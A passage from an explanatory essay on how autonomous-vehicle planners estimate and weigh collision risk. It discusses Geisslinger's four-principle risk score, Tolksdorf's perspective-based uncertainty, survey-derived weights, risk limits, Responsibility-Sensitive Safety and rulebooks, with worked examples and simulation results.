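The sum covers all N other road users o and all future time steps n. R is the risk at each step, w is a weight, and γ is a discount that can make later steps count less. Longer exposure increases the total. But the total is no longer a probability, and it grows if engineers divide the same two seconds into smaller steps without also reducing the weight.

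Geisslinger also considered a discount, which is reasonable because the planner replaces each plan after a tenth of a second. He rejected it because it would add another number to tune and make risk harder to separate from the other costs. His planner ignores anything more than two seconds ahead, which is in effect an extreme discount. In his preliminary tests, longer horizons took more computing time without clearly improving the results. Two seconds is short for overtaking, though. The pass described earlier took 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so when the AV pulls out, its risk estimate doesn't yet include the moment when it has to return to its lane before the oncoming car arrives.

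### Risk from another road user's perspective

For each pair of road users, Geisslinger and colleagues calculate one collision probability, which reflects the AV's uncertainty about the other person's movement. They multiply it by the harm each person would suffer. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that the other person's uncertainty about the AV should count as well. Their example is an AV that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in ahead of it. The AV's sensors have a clear view, so it estimates a low risk, but the other driver may not have seen the AV.

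Their planner therefore estimates the risk of each possible collision twice, once from the AV's perspective, where the other road user's future position is uncertain, and once from the other road user's perspective, where the AV's future position is uncertain. For the second estimate, the planner centres the distribution of the AV's possible positions on the trajectory it is considering, and makes the distribution wider or narrower depending on how predictable the AV is to that person. In both cases, the risk is the expected severity over all the positions in which the two would touch. The planner can minimise the AV's estimate (which the researchers call egoistic), the others' estimates (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective).

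In the cyclist example, the AV's forecast gives a collision probability of 0.6%. A cyclist who hasn't noticed the car might be twice as uncertain about its position, with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. From the cyclist's perspective, the probability is then about 11%, so the collective cost of the pass is much higher than the AV's own estimate. If the cyclist has looked round and seen the car, the two probabilities may be almost the same. In one of Tolksdorf and colleagues' merging scenarios, the AV accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low. When their uncertainty was moderate or high, the AV slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back.

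It is hard to know what other people expect. Models that predict this are still at an early stage, so the researchers set the uncertainty by hand at three levels and used the same level for everyone within a scenario. The simulations therefore didn't test whether the planner could distinguish a driver who is watching the AV from one who has it in a blind spot, which is the case that motivates the method.

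The second estimate also may not be a risk of injury. Whether two vehicles collide depends on where they go, and a driver's expectations matter only if they change what the driver does. A surprised driver may brake or swerve, so an AV that avoids surprising people could well prevent crashes. The collective setting lowered the estimated risk to others and left the AV slightly worse off, but the other vehicles in the simulations didn't react to the AV, so this result can't show whether less surprise leads to fewer injuries.

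Tolksdorf and colleagues also say, incorrectly, that the 2022 planner ignores differences in severity between road users. Its harm formula gives very different values for a pedestrian and a car passenger. Their own experiments handle severity less fully than that planner does. They use a model based on kinetic energy and don't completely switch the two parties' speeds when they switch perspectives, because that would have made the results hard to compare. They expect a better severity model to widen the gap between perspectives. Their main contribution is the treatment of uncertainty, which a planner could combine with separate harm curves for protected and unprotected people.

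Neither planner counts the risk of a collision between two other road users, although the AV's choice of trajectory can affect that risk. For example, if an AV pulls out and an oncoming driver swerves onto the pavement, the AV has put the pedestrian there in danger, but neither planner includes that danger in the trajectory's risk. Geisslinger argues that the trajectory doesn't affect this risk, given that his model covers only direct interactions.

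The risk estimates are also unbalanced because the AV calculates its own risk of colliding with several road users, but for each of them it calculates only the risk of colliding with the AV. If the planner compared these totals, the AV would nearly always seem to be in the most danger. To make the risks more equal, Geisslinger's planner therefore compares them one pair at a time.

### Where the estimates go wrong

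Small forecast errors can greatly change the estimated risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues also used WaleNet, and found that it often made overconfident, physically impossible predictions, particularly for the first few time steps. When a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with one from a simple model that assumes constant speed and turning rate, with uncertainty that grows over time. In the cyclist example, if the true standard deviation is 0.4 metres but the network gives 0.3, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.04% instead of 0.62%. Changing the weights enough to make up for an error of that size would distort the planner's other decisions.

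Geisslinger describes another source of underestimation. The bell-shaped distributions assign some probability to places beyond the edge of the road, where the vehicle can't go. That probability should be assigned to positions on the road, so the planner's estimates for those positions are too low.

His risk model also covers only uncertainty about future movement, not errors in detecting and locating people, which may affect some groups more than others. The planner has no forecast for a child hidden behind a parked van, so the child adds nothing to the estimated risk of any trajectory, and a low total may mean only that the AV's view is limited. A planner can compensate by assuming that someone might step out from behind the van, but the developer then has to choose how likely that is. A higher probability reduces the risk to the child but makes the car slow down beside every parked van.

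Weaknesses in crash records carry over to the harm curves. US police officers code injuries on the KABCO scale, which runs from K for killed to O for no apparent injury. Researchers who want MAIS levels must convert these codes, for example with the method that Wang (2023) prepared for NHTSA in *KABCO-to-MAIS translators*. The fitted curves can also contradict each other. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) plots NHTSA's curves and finds that, when delta-v exceeds 85 km/h, the curve for injuries of any level is inconsistent with the curves for more severe injuries. The probability of any injury should never be lower than the probability of a severe one, because the first includes the second.

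Records of minor crashes are often missing. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fits logistic curves to GIDAS, the German crash database behind the pedestrian curve in the table. GIDAS includes only crashes that caused injuries, so according to the paper, its probabilities of severe injury may be slightly too high. For example, if 50 of 1,000 collisions at the same speed cause severe injuries, 450 cause slight injuries and 500 cause none, the true risk of severe injury is 5%, but a database without the 500 injury-free collisions would give 10%.

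The missing records may inflate the estimated harm to people in cars more than the estimated harm to cyclists, because a collision with a car probably injures most cyclists, whereas many collisions between two cars hurt nobody. If so, a planner that relies on these estimates will keep slightly too far from other cars and too close to bicycles.

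## Weighing one person's risk against another's

Once a planner has estimated each person's risk, it has to combine the estimates into one score for each trajectory. The simplest method is to add them up, as Goodall's formula does. But the total can be the same whether a trajectory puts all the risk on one cyclist or spreads it over three people. Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, wanted their planner to distinguish these cases, so they built its risk score from four principles.

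### Four principles in one score

Geisslinger and colleagues begin with the average risk, which they call the Bayes principle:

J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Here R₁ to Rₙ are the risks to the n road users in the scene, including the AV. Under this utilitarian reasoning, a risk to one person is acceptable if it spares others a larger one.

An average doesn't show who bears the risk, so the planner adds an equality term, which is the average difference between two people's risks:

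J_E = Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (number of pairs)

This term penalises a trajectory that exposes one person to an exceptionally high risk to keep the total risk low. It also tends to protect cyclists and pedestrians. A collision with a car harms them far more than it harms the car's passengers, so the main way to narrow the gap in risk is to make the collision less likely.

Because risk multiplies probability by harm, a likely minor injury and an unlikely severe one can have the same value. The maximin term separates them by leaving probability out:

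J_M = (highest Hᵢ)^γ

Hᵢ is the harm that person i would suffer in a collision, and γ is an exponent of at least 1. Under this principle, the best trajectory is the one whose worst possible injury is least severe, however unlikely that injury is. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members.

Collision probabilities are usually tiny, which makes the risks tiny too, so the exponent scales down harm values that would otherwise outweigh them. Harm values lie between 0 and 1, and raising a harm of 0.5 to the power of 10 reduces it to about 0.001. Geisslinger set the adjustment empirically to bring the average maximin cost into a similar range to the other costs.

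Finally, the planner gives less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger:

J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ

The responsibility value rᵢ starts at 0 and stays below 1. In the dissertation, the complete risk score is:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

Subtracting the last term has the same effect as multiplying each person's risk by 1 − rᵢ before averaging. The risk to someone with a responsibility of 0.5 therefore counts half as much as the same risk to someone with none.

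### A cyclist swerves into the lane

Suppose that a cyclist swerves into the AV's lane while a car approaches in the other one. If the AV brakes in its lane, it has a 10% chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.4. If it swerves, that chance falls to 2%, but there is a 3% chance of a head-on collision, with a harm of 0.5 to both the AV's passenger and the oncoming driver. (All these figures are invented.)

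| Manoeuvre | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Oncoming driver's risk | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Swerve | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.5 |

With risks this high, the planner would probably find no trajectory within its risk limit, so it would ignore comfort and delay. The next table gives the terms of the risk score, with every weight at 1 and no discount for responsibility. The lower value in each row is in bold.

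| Term | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.0133 | **0.0127** |
| Equality | 0.0267 | **0.0047** |
| Worst harm, exponent 1 | **0.4000** | 0.5000 |
| Worst harm, exponent 10 | **0.0001** | 0.0010 |
| Total, exponent 1 | **0.4400** | 0.5173 |
| Total, exponent 10 | 0.0401 | **0.0183** |

The average-risk and equality terms favour swerving, while the worst-harm term favours braking. With an exponent of 1, the worst-harm term is large enough to outweigh the other two, and the AV brakes. With an exponent of 10, it has little effect, and the AV swerves. The switch from braking to swerving happens at an exponent of about 4.9. Engineers introduced the exponent to put the terms on a similar scale, but it also determines whether the cyclist or the two people in cars bear most of the risk.

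The exponent also changes which injuries matter. At an exponent of 10, a harm of 0.5 counts as 0.001, but a harm of 0.9 counts as 0.35, far more than almost any risk in normal driving. The term would then have little effect in slow traffic and a very large one at high speed, even if the collision had a probability of one in a million. Bell-shaped forecasts never give a probability of exactly zero, so a planner that uses this term also needs to ignore possible collisions below some cut-off, which the printed formula doesn't include.

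Dividing the total risk by the number of road users causes another problem. Geisslinger and colleagues do this to keep the costs on the same scale on quiet and busy roads, but it means that people in no danger lower the average. If a trajectory gives one pedestrian a risk of 0.01 and nobody else any risk, the average is 0.005 with two road users in the scene and 0.001 with ten. The cost of delay doesn't shrink in the same way, so on a crowded street the planner would accept more danger to that pedestrian to save the same amount of time.

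Bystanders can change the choice between two emergency manoeuvres. In the cyclist example with an exponent of 10, suppose that the AV also detects 17 people on the pavement whom neither manoeuvre can hit. Their presence dilutes average risk and equality but not worst harm, so the AV brakes instead of swerving, even though the risk each manoeuvre poses to each person is unchanged. Using total risk instead of the average would solve part of the problem, because each person's risk would then count the same regardless of who else was nearby.

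### The discount for responsibility

The planner assigns responsibility partly by using what Geisslinger and colleagues call a reachable set, the area that a road user can physically and legally reach by a given moment. If a possible collision with a cyclist lies outside the cyclist's reachable set, the cyclist would have to break a traffic rule to be there, so the planner assigns the cyclist some responsibility. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small share of responsibility however well they drive, because the mass of their vehicles makes the road more dangerous. The researchers left the exact values open, but they note that running a red light is worse than failing to signal.

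The published versions of the formula treat this discount differently. In their first preprint, from July 2022, Geisslinger and colleagues subtract w_B J_R without dividing it by n. With three people in the scene, each person's risk counts for a third in the average, so subtracting half of the cyclist's risk gives that risk a negative weight. A higher risk to the cyclist would then improve that part of the score. The later preprint misprints the last term as w_B J_B, which, taken literally, would cancel the average risk. In his dissertation, Geisslinger warns that the planner could end up trying to endanger a responsible person, and he prevents this by dividing the term by n. A developer should use that version and check that the code matches it.

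In the cyclist example, a responsibility value above about 0.06 is enough to make the discounted average risk favour braking. But the discount doesn't apply to the equality term, so with equal weights and an exponent of 10, the AV would still swerve at a responsibility of 0.5, or even close to 1. How much protection a careless cyclist loses therefore depends on the equality weight as well as the responsibility value.

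Geisslinger and colleagues defend the discount partly as a deterrent. If pedestrians know an AV will always stop, some may step out in front of it on purpose. But the discount can deter them only if they know about it, and it also applies to people who made an honest mistake. Geisslinger acknowledges that the discount can look like punishment, but suggests seeing it as a duty to avoid collisions, like the duty to give way.

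Even on that view, the AV has to judge responsibility from limited information. The preprint cites the philosopher Antti Kauppinen on the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one who is fleeing an attacker. Geisslinger adds that a vehicle may seem responsible when it is only reacting to another vehicle outside the AV's sensor range. The cyclist in the example may have swerved to avoid a car door that the AV couldn't see. A developer who can't rule out such explanations has good reason to keep the discount small.

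### Principles that pull in different directions

Geisslinger acknowledges that the principles conflict. He uses three invented choices to show that applying any one principle alone can give an answer that many people would reject.

| Principle applied alone | What it chooses | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | One person has a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm, and the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6 |
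| Equality | Both are certain to suffer the greatest possible harm | One has a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1, and the other is safe |
| Worst harm | Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm |

In the most extreme example, two certain catastrophes count as better than one small chance of a slight injury under the equality principle, because the catastrophes are equal. Equality can improve when someone becomes worse off and nobody gains, a problem philosophers call the levelling-down objection.

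Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised how the planner uses ethical principles. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, the objection is that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

Someone could accept everything Rawls wrote about justice and still reject the planner's maximin term, because the planner uses the rule differently. Rawls used maximin to choose the basic institutions of a society, where the worst-off are the people with the poorest prospects in life. He considered the rule suitable when people have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities. The planner applies it to a single manoeuvre, identifies the worst-off by the worst injury that could happen in the next two seconds, and disregards probabilities it has already calculated.

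Geisslinger's dissertation answers some of these concerns. It treats the conflicts as a reason to combine the principles, since each can correct the others' worst mistakes. This works in the equality example above, where average risk and worst harm both strongly favour the small chance of a slight injury. It works less well in the cyclist example, where both options are defensible and the choice depends on an exponent in the weighted sum that nobody has justified ethically.

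The dissertation also explains how he chose the four principles in the risk score, and a limit on acceptable risk, from ten candidates in the literature. He rejected egoism and altruism because both require the planner to know which person is in the AV, whereas under Rawls's idea of fairness, people choose without knowing their own position. He rejected choosing at random because it would be hard to justify following a trajectory that the planner had scored as worse. Asking everyone for consent is impossible when the AV plans ten times a second, although people could consent to the weights in advance.

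Geisslinger accepts that choosing from the literature can't guarantee a complete set, and he presents the planner as an improvement on existing ones and a starting point for discussion. That defence is reasonable for a research prototype, but it wouldn't be enough for a company that wanted to call its vehicles fair because they used this formula. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) note similar criticism that ethical planners lack transparency about how they resolve conflicts and fit legal or social expectations. Poszler, who co-wrote the planner paper, later proposed a further decision model in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024), along with a list of value-laden terms that still need a technical definition.

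### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems. Some scenarios use recorded traffic, and researchers designed others to be dangerous. They compared an ethical planner, which weighted the principles equally, with a selfish one that minimised only the AV's own risk and a standard one that left risk out of its score.

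The researchers first compared the 100 highest risks that each planner produced for each group of road users. The ethical planner's were much lower than the selfish planner's for vulnerable road users and about the same for the AV. The simulated collisions gave a less clear result, because the two planners did similar amounts of harm to people outside the AV. The researchers attributed this discrepancy to the small number of collisions and errors in the risk model.

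Geisslinger later ran the scenarios with survey weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm. He also tested each of these principles alone. The table shows the total harm from all collisions, where a total of 15 corresponds to roughly 15 serious injuries. The dissertation's figure for third parties includes vulnerable road users, but the table lists them separately.

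| Planner | AV | Vulnerable road users | Other third parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Most of the reduction in harm comes from including risk in the score at all. Even the selfish planner caused little more than half as much harm as the standard one. It reduced harm to every group because avoiding a collision to protect the passenger also protects the other party.

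The ethical planner did less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish one. Total harm to the AV rose by 0.51, while the total for other third parties, mainly people in other vehicles, rose by 1.07. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the AV, but other third parties bore about twice as much of the shift as the AV did. Someone who thinks an AV's passengers should bear the harm shifted away from cyclists would need a different cost function.

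The combined planner also did little better than one that used only average risk, its simplest part, which did slightly less harm to the AV and other third parties and only slightly more to vulnerable road users. These results support including other people's risk, but they are weak evidence for combining several principles. Equality was the only other principle that clearly produced different results. The planner that used only equality did the least harm to vulnerable road users, but over five points more harm to the AV than the average-risk planner did.

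Although the worst-harm term is meant to protect the worst-off, a planner using it alone did more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner. A planner that ignores probability can accept a likely collision to make an unlikely one less severe. Geisslinger found that the term correlated with the cost for deviating from the target speed, and he explains that speed is an explicit part of the harm model. Some of the term's apparent priority for the worst-off may therefore be a preference about speed, which engineers could express more directly.

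None of these figures predicts injuries on real roads. The scenarios are much more dangerous than ordinary traffic, and a few collisions can change a total as small as 1.5. Other road users follow fixed paths and don't react to the AV, so a car behind may drive slowly into it when a human driver would have stopped. Because they can't avoid a collision, only the AV can be responsible for avoiding one, so neither the paper nor the dissertation tested the responsibility term.

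Other researchers can repeat the comparison using the Munich institute's code repository, *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* (TUMFTM), which includes settings for the ethical, selfish and standard planners. Running all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor. Adding traffic that reacts to the AV would be a useful extension.

The planners' trajectories are usually so similar that someone watching a single scenario would hardly notice a difference. In a few scenarios, though, two principles favoured positions two seconds ahead that were more than 15 metres apart on average. Those scenarios are the most useful for comparing principles, because a planner's choice in them reveals something about its weights.

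### Balancing the AV's risk against everyone else's

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the egoistic, altruistic and collective settings of their planner in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in merging traffic and 65 from recordings of a US highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the others, one run for each level of uncertainty about the AV's movements.

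The collective setting, which averages the AV's and the others' estimates, raised the AV's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% compared with the egoistic setting and lowered the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The AV lost little time, travelling an average of 52.3 metres at the T-junctions with the egoistic setting and about 52 with the collective one. The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the AV at much more risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did, and the AV covered as little as 46.4 metres at the T-junctions.

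The percentages don't show that others gained more than the AV lost, because each is relative to a different starting value. If the AV's cost were 100 and another person's were 10, an 8% increase for the AV would add 8, while a 22% cut for the other person would remove only 2.2. Some improvement was also to be expected, because the collective planner minimises the same costs that the researchers used to judge it, whereas the egoistic planner leaves out half of them.

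The study measured modelled risk, not injuries, and as in the Munich study, the other traffic didn't react. Four-fifths of the scenarios were at T-junctions, and the results don't show vulnerable road users separately. The study suggests that, in these scenarios, a planner could take much better account of others' estimated risk without making the AV much slower or putting it in much more danger. The altruistic results also suggest that giving less weight to passengers' risk doesn't automatically make everyone else safer.

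### Where the weights could come from

In a book quoted by Hölzer, Paulo and Kirchmair write that "we the people have to decide" such trade-offs. Surveys like the Moral Machine can't supply weights for a planner, because their questions involve deaths that are certain to happen. Geisslinger therefore designed a survey about risk, the TUM Ethical Vehicle Experiment. It has nine questions, each with two options and two people. Each person has a probability of a collision and a harm from 0 to 1. The questions don't mention cars, and participants judge as outsiders, without knowing which person they might be.

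The explanation before the questions included this example:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average risk | Difference in risk | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 | Safe | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| B | 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 | 20% chance of a harm of 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

Both options have the same average risk, so the choice depends on the other two principles. Option A is worse on equality by 0.4 and better on worst harm by 0.4, so anyone who chooses it must give more weight to worst harm than to equality. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and a computer searches for the combination that best fits all nine answers.

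Geisslinger recruited 273 participants through LinkedIn and the published paper on the planner, then excluded those who had answered any question in under two seconds, which left 247. Their mean weights were 53.5% for average risk, 34.7% for worst harm and 11.7% for equality. The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers, so the model describes most people's choices well.

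The averages are much less convincing as settings for a vehicle. Four out of five participants were men, and most participants were in their twenties and from Germany. Individual weights for worst harm also ranged over about 85 percentage points, and participants were split on a question that set average risk against worst harm. Geisslinger himself calls the average a compromise, not a consensus. Many participants might find it as unacceptable as the opposite extreme.

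A larger and more representative sample wouldn't fix the difference in scale between the example question and the planner. The question involves probabilities of 20% or more, while the ethical planner's average risk to the AV in simulation was about 3 in 100,000. Someone who would accept a higher average risk to avoid a 20% chance of the worst possible injury might not do so to avoid a one-in-a-million chance. The example also uses the harm values without an exponent, whereas the planner needs one to shrink them.

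In the cyclist example, the AV brakes at an exponent of 1 and swerves at an exponent of 10 with either the survey weights or equal weights. With the survey weights, it switches from braking to swerving at an exponent of about 6.5 instead of 4.9. The survey participants didn't choose the exponent, so their answers don't determine whether the AV brakes or swerves.

The survey also did not cover the discount for responsibility or the weight given to delay. Geisslinger proposes adding a question about a pedestrian who crosses on a red light, with five options that shift different amounts of risk from the pedestrian to the AV. A question about delay would be at least as important.

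Suryana and colleagues give weights to people instead of principles. In their simulation, an AV comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. They score four trajectories from the points of view of a policymaker who wants the AV to obey the rules, a driver who wants to save time and a cyclist who wants space. With equal weights, the closest pass scores highest and staying behind the cyclist scores lowest.

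Equal weights aren't necessarily neutral, because the result also depends on how quickly each person's score falls. In this model, coming one metre closer than the cyclist's preferred distance lowers the cyclist's score at that moment by only 18%. A steeper curve could change the ranking even if the weights stayed the same. The researchers also multiply the total by a factor that falls as the weights become less equal and reaches zero if anyone's weight is zero. But for any given set of weights, this factor is the same for all four trajectories, so it can't change which one scores highest.

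People might find it easier to judge outcomes than weights. A survey could show them the simulated harm to each group and ask which result they could accept. In Geisslinger's scenarios, for example, changing from average risk alone to equality alone reduced the harm to vulnerable road users by 0.69 and raised the harm to the AV by 5.42. Participants could say whether that exchange was fair without understanding the formula. Engineers would then look for weights that produced an acceptable result, and would have to repeat the search whenever a new forecasting model or a different mix of traffic changed the outcomes. Geisslinger similarly suggests asking people whether they could agree to a proposed setting, instead of which one they prefer.

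## Limits and priorities that no trade-off may override

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one term can offset a loss on another. Geisslinger shows this with a simulated AV that comes up behind a slow scooter on a rural road while trucks approach in the other lane. The planner accepts more risk to pass the scooter as the AV's speed falls further below its target, and the AV overtakes. A higher weight on risk would make overtaking rarer, but it wouldn't rule out any particular level of danger. A planner that must refuse some risks, however much time they save, needs a different structure.

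### A maximum acceptable risk

Geisslinger ran the scooter scenario again with a limit on risk, R_max, of 1 in 10 million. The overtaking trajectories that had scored best now exceeded the limit, so the AV stayed behind the scooter without needing a specific rule about scooters or passing distances. But the limit works only if the planner plans far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, it can't properly assess the risk of overtaking, and the AV may be in danger before the limit has any effect.

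To apply the limit, Geisslinger and colleagues sort the trajectories into four validity levels, using tests such as whether the car can physically follow a trajectory and whether the trajectory's risk is within R_max. The planner always chooses from the highest level that contains a trajectory. It therefore still selects one when none meets the limit, based on risk alone.

If the limit were zero, no trajectory in traffic would ever qualify for the top level, because the forecasts never rule out a collision completely. Even a car that keeps to its lane would exceed the limit. The planner would always compare trajectories on risk alone, without rewarding progress, and would usually choose to stand still. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

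Geisslinger tested less extreme limits in the same 2,000 scenarios as before, using the planner with survey weights.

| Maximum acceptable risk | Average risk, per 100,000 | Total harm in collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.83 | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.38 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.62 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | **2.46** | **12.00** |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.48 | 12.73 |

The best limit reduced total harm by about a fifth, but the strictest did slightly worse. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulated traffic, which doesn't react and may run into an AV that slows down. The AV's average speed even rose slightly under stricter limits, so we can't tell from these results how much delay a limit would cause on a real road. The limit also barely changed how harm was divided between the AV, vulnerable road users and others. It restricts how much risk a trajectory may create, and the weights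 still determine who bears the remaining risk.

*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), also from Munich, proposes choosing the limit by weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do for medicines, and by comparing AVs with other ways of travelling. But a limit for one trajectory is hard to compare with a risk per trip or per year. If an AV exposed one person to a risk of 1 in 10 million in every two seconds of driving, it would seriously injure or kill someone about once every 5,600 hours, or about every 18 months for a robotaxi that drove ten hours a day. Real AVs would spend most of their time far below the limit, but the limit doesn't guarantee that.

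Even a very low hourly limit allows accidents in a large fleet. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* considers 100,000 vehicles that each use a driver-assistance system for 1,000 hours, where the system causes one death per billion hours of use. The chance of at least one death is then about 10%.

### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A different approach is to define what a careful driver must do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed such a definition in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and based it on the duty of care. They wanted a mathematical guarantee of safety because test driving could not provide one. To show that an AV causes no more than one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive about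 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see well, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, the researchers calculate a safe following distance from the worst case that a driver can reasonably expect. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond and may still be accelerating during that time. It then brakes, perhaps less sharply than the car in front. The gap between them must be at least as large as the difference between their stopping distances:

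d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or more, and the front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

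Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car (all invented figures). The rear car covers 7.2 metres before it brakes and another 27.7 metres while braking. The front car stops in 12.1 metres, so the safe distance is 22.8 metres. The table shows how the safe distance changes when one assumption changes at a time.

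| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 23 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 34 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 14 m |
| The front car brakes at 6 m/s² or less | 19 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 35 m |

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at the required rate after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the model with a theorem prover, software for verifying mathematical proofs, and also proves that no collisions occur along the direction of travel.

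The RSS proof covers two cars at a time, but it extends to heavy traffic because each nearby vehicle sets an upper limit on the AV's acceleration, and the AV can satisfy all of these limits by obeying the lowest. The researchers chose the rules carefully to make this possible. For example, RSS doesn't require a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. Since the duties RSS does impose can't conflict, it needs no weights to rank them.

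The formula for oncoming traffic is similar, but RSS requires a car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder than the other car. If the AV brakes at 4 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s², with the other figures unchanged, the safe distance at 50 km/h is 79 metres. In the overtaking example near the start, the AV and the oncoming car together cover 100 metres while the AV passes the cyclist. To keep a safe distance until it is back in its lane, the AV would need about 180 metres of clear road when it pulls out.

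### What RSS leaves undecided

The safe distance depends on assumptions about braking and response times, which the proof doesn't establish. An AV that assumes the car in front can stop instantly will rarely hit anyone but will hold up traffic, while assuming gentler braking improves traffic flow but makes the guarantee fail more often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, which would make the trade-off between safety and delay public and the same for every vehicle.

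The formula for following distance also does not account for the severity of injuries. At the same speed, it gives the same gap for a motorcyclist as for a truck unless the braking assumptions differ, even though a collision would do the motorcyclist far more harm.

RSS gives little guidance on what to do once a collision is unavoidable. Its fifth rule applies only when the AV can avoid an accident without causing another. Geisslinger cites early research suggesting that planners built around responsibility could put avoiding blame ahead of preventing accidents, even while a collision is still avoidable.

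Some of the rules are also hard to analyse because the original paper describes them with equations of motion rather than formal logic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) partly addresses this problem by treating RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving, combined with permission to drive assertively. The line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

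### Rulebooks

Avoiding a collision sometimes means breaking another rule, such as crossing a solid line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to rank such rules. The method was developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving company that later became part of Motional.

Each rule in a rulebook has a score for how badly a trajectory breaks it. For a speed limit, the score can be the number of seconds that the car spends above the limit. For a rule against harming people, it can be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. When the planner can't obey every rule, it can use these scores to choose the least serious breach. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-priority rule.

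A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. Developers can choose the order of those pairs, and they can combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum. In one test, the AV had to pass a stationary vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed closer when the order was reversed.

Another test involved a collision that the AV couldn't avoid. The researchers gave the planner of a Renault Zoe false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead. One was coming the wrong way in the AV's lane and the other was in the opposite lane. The AV was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the AV swerved towards the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this gave it more room to slow down. When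 avoiding collisions that were the AV's fault took priority over avoiding those that a third party caused, it stayed in its lane, which meant a faster impact.

Censi and colleagues said that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. They estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. The only priority they considered settled was that human safety comes first. They thought the other safety and liability priorities should be set in regulations after a public debate, not chosen by engineers.

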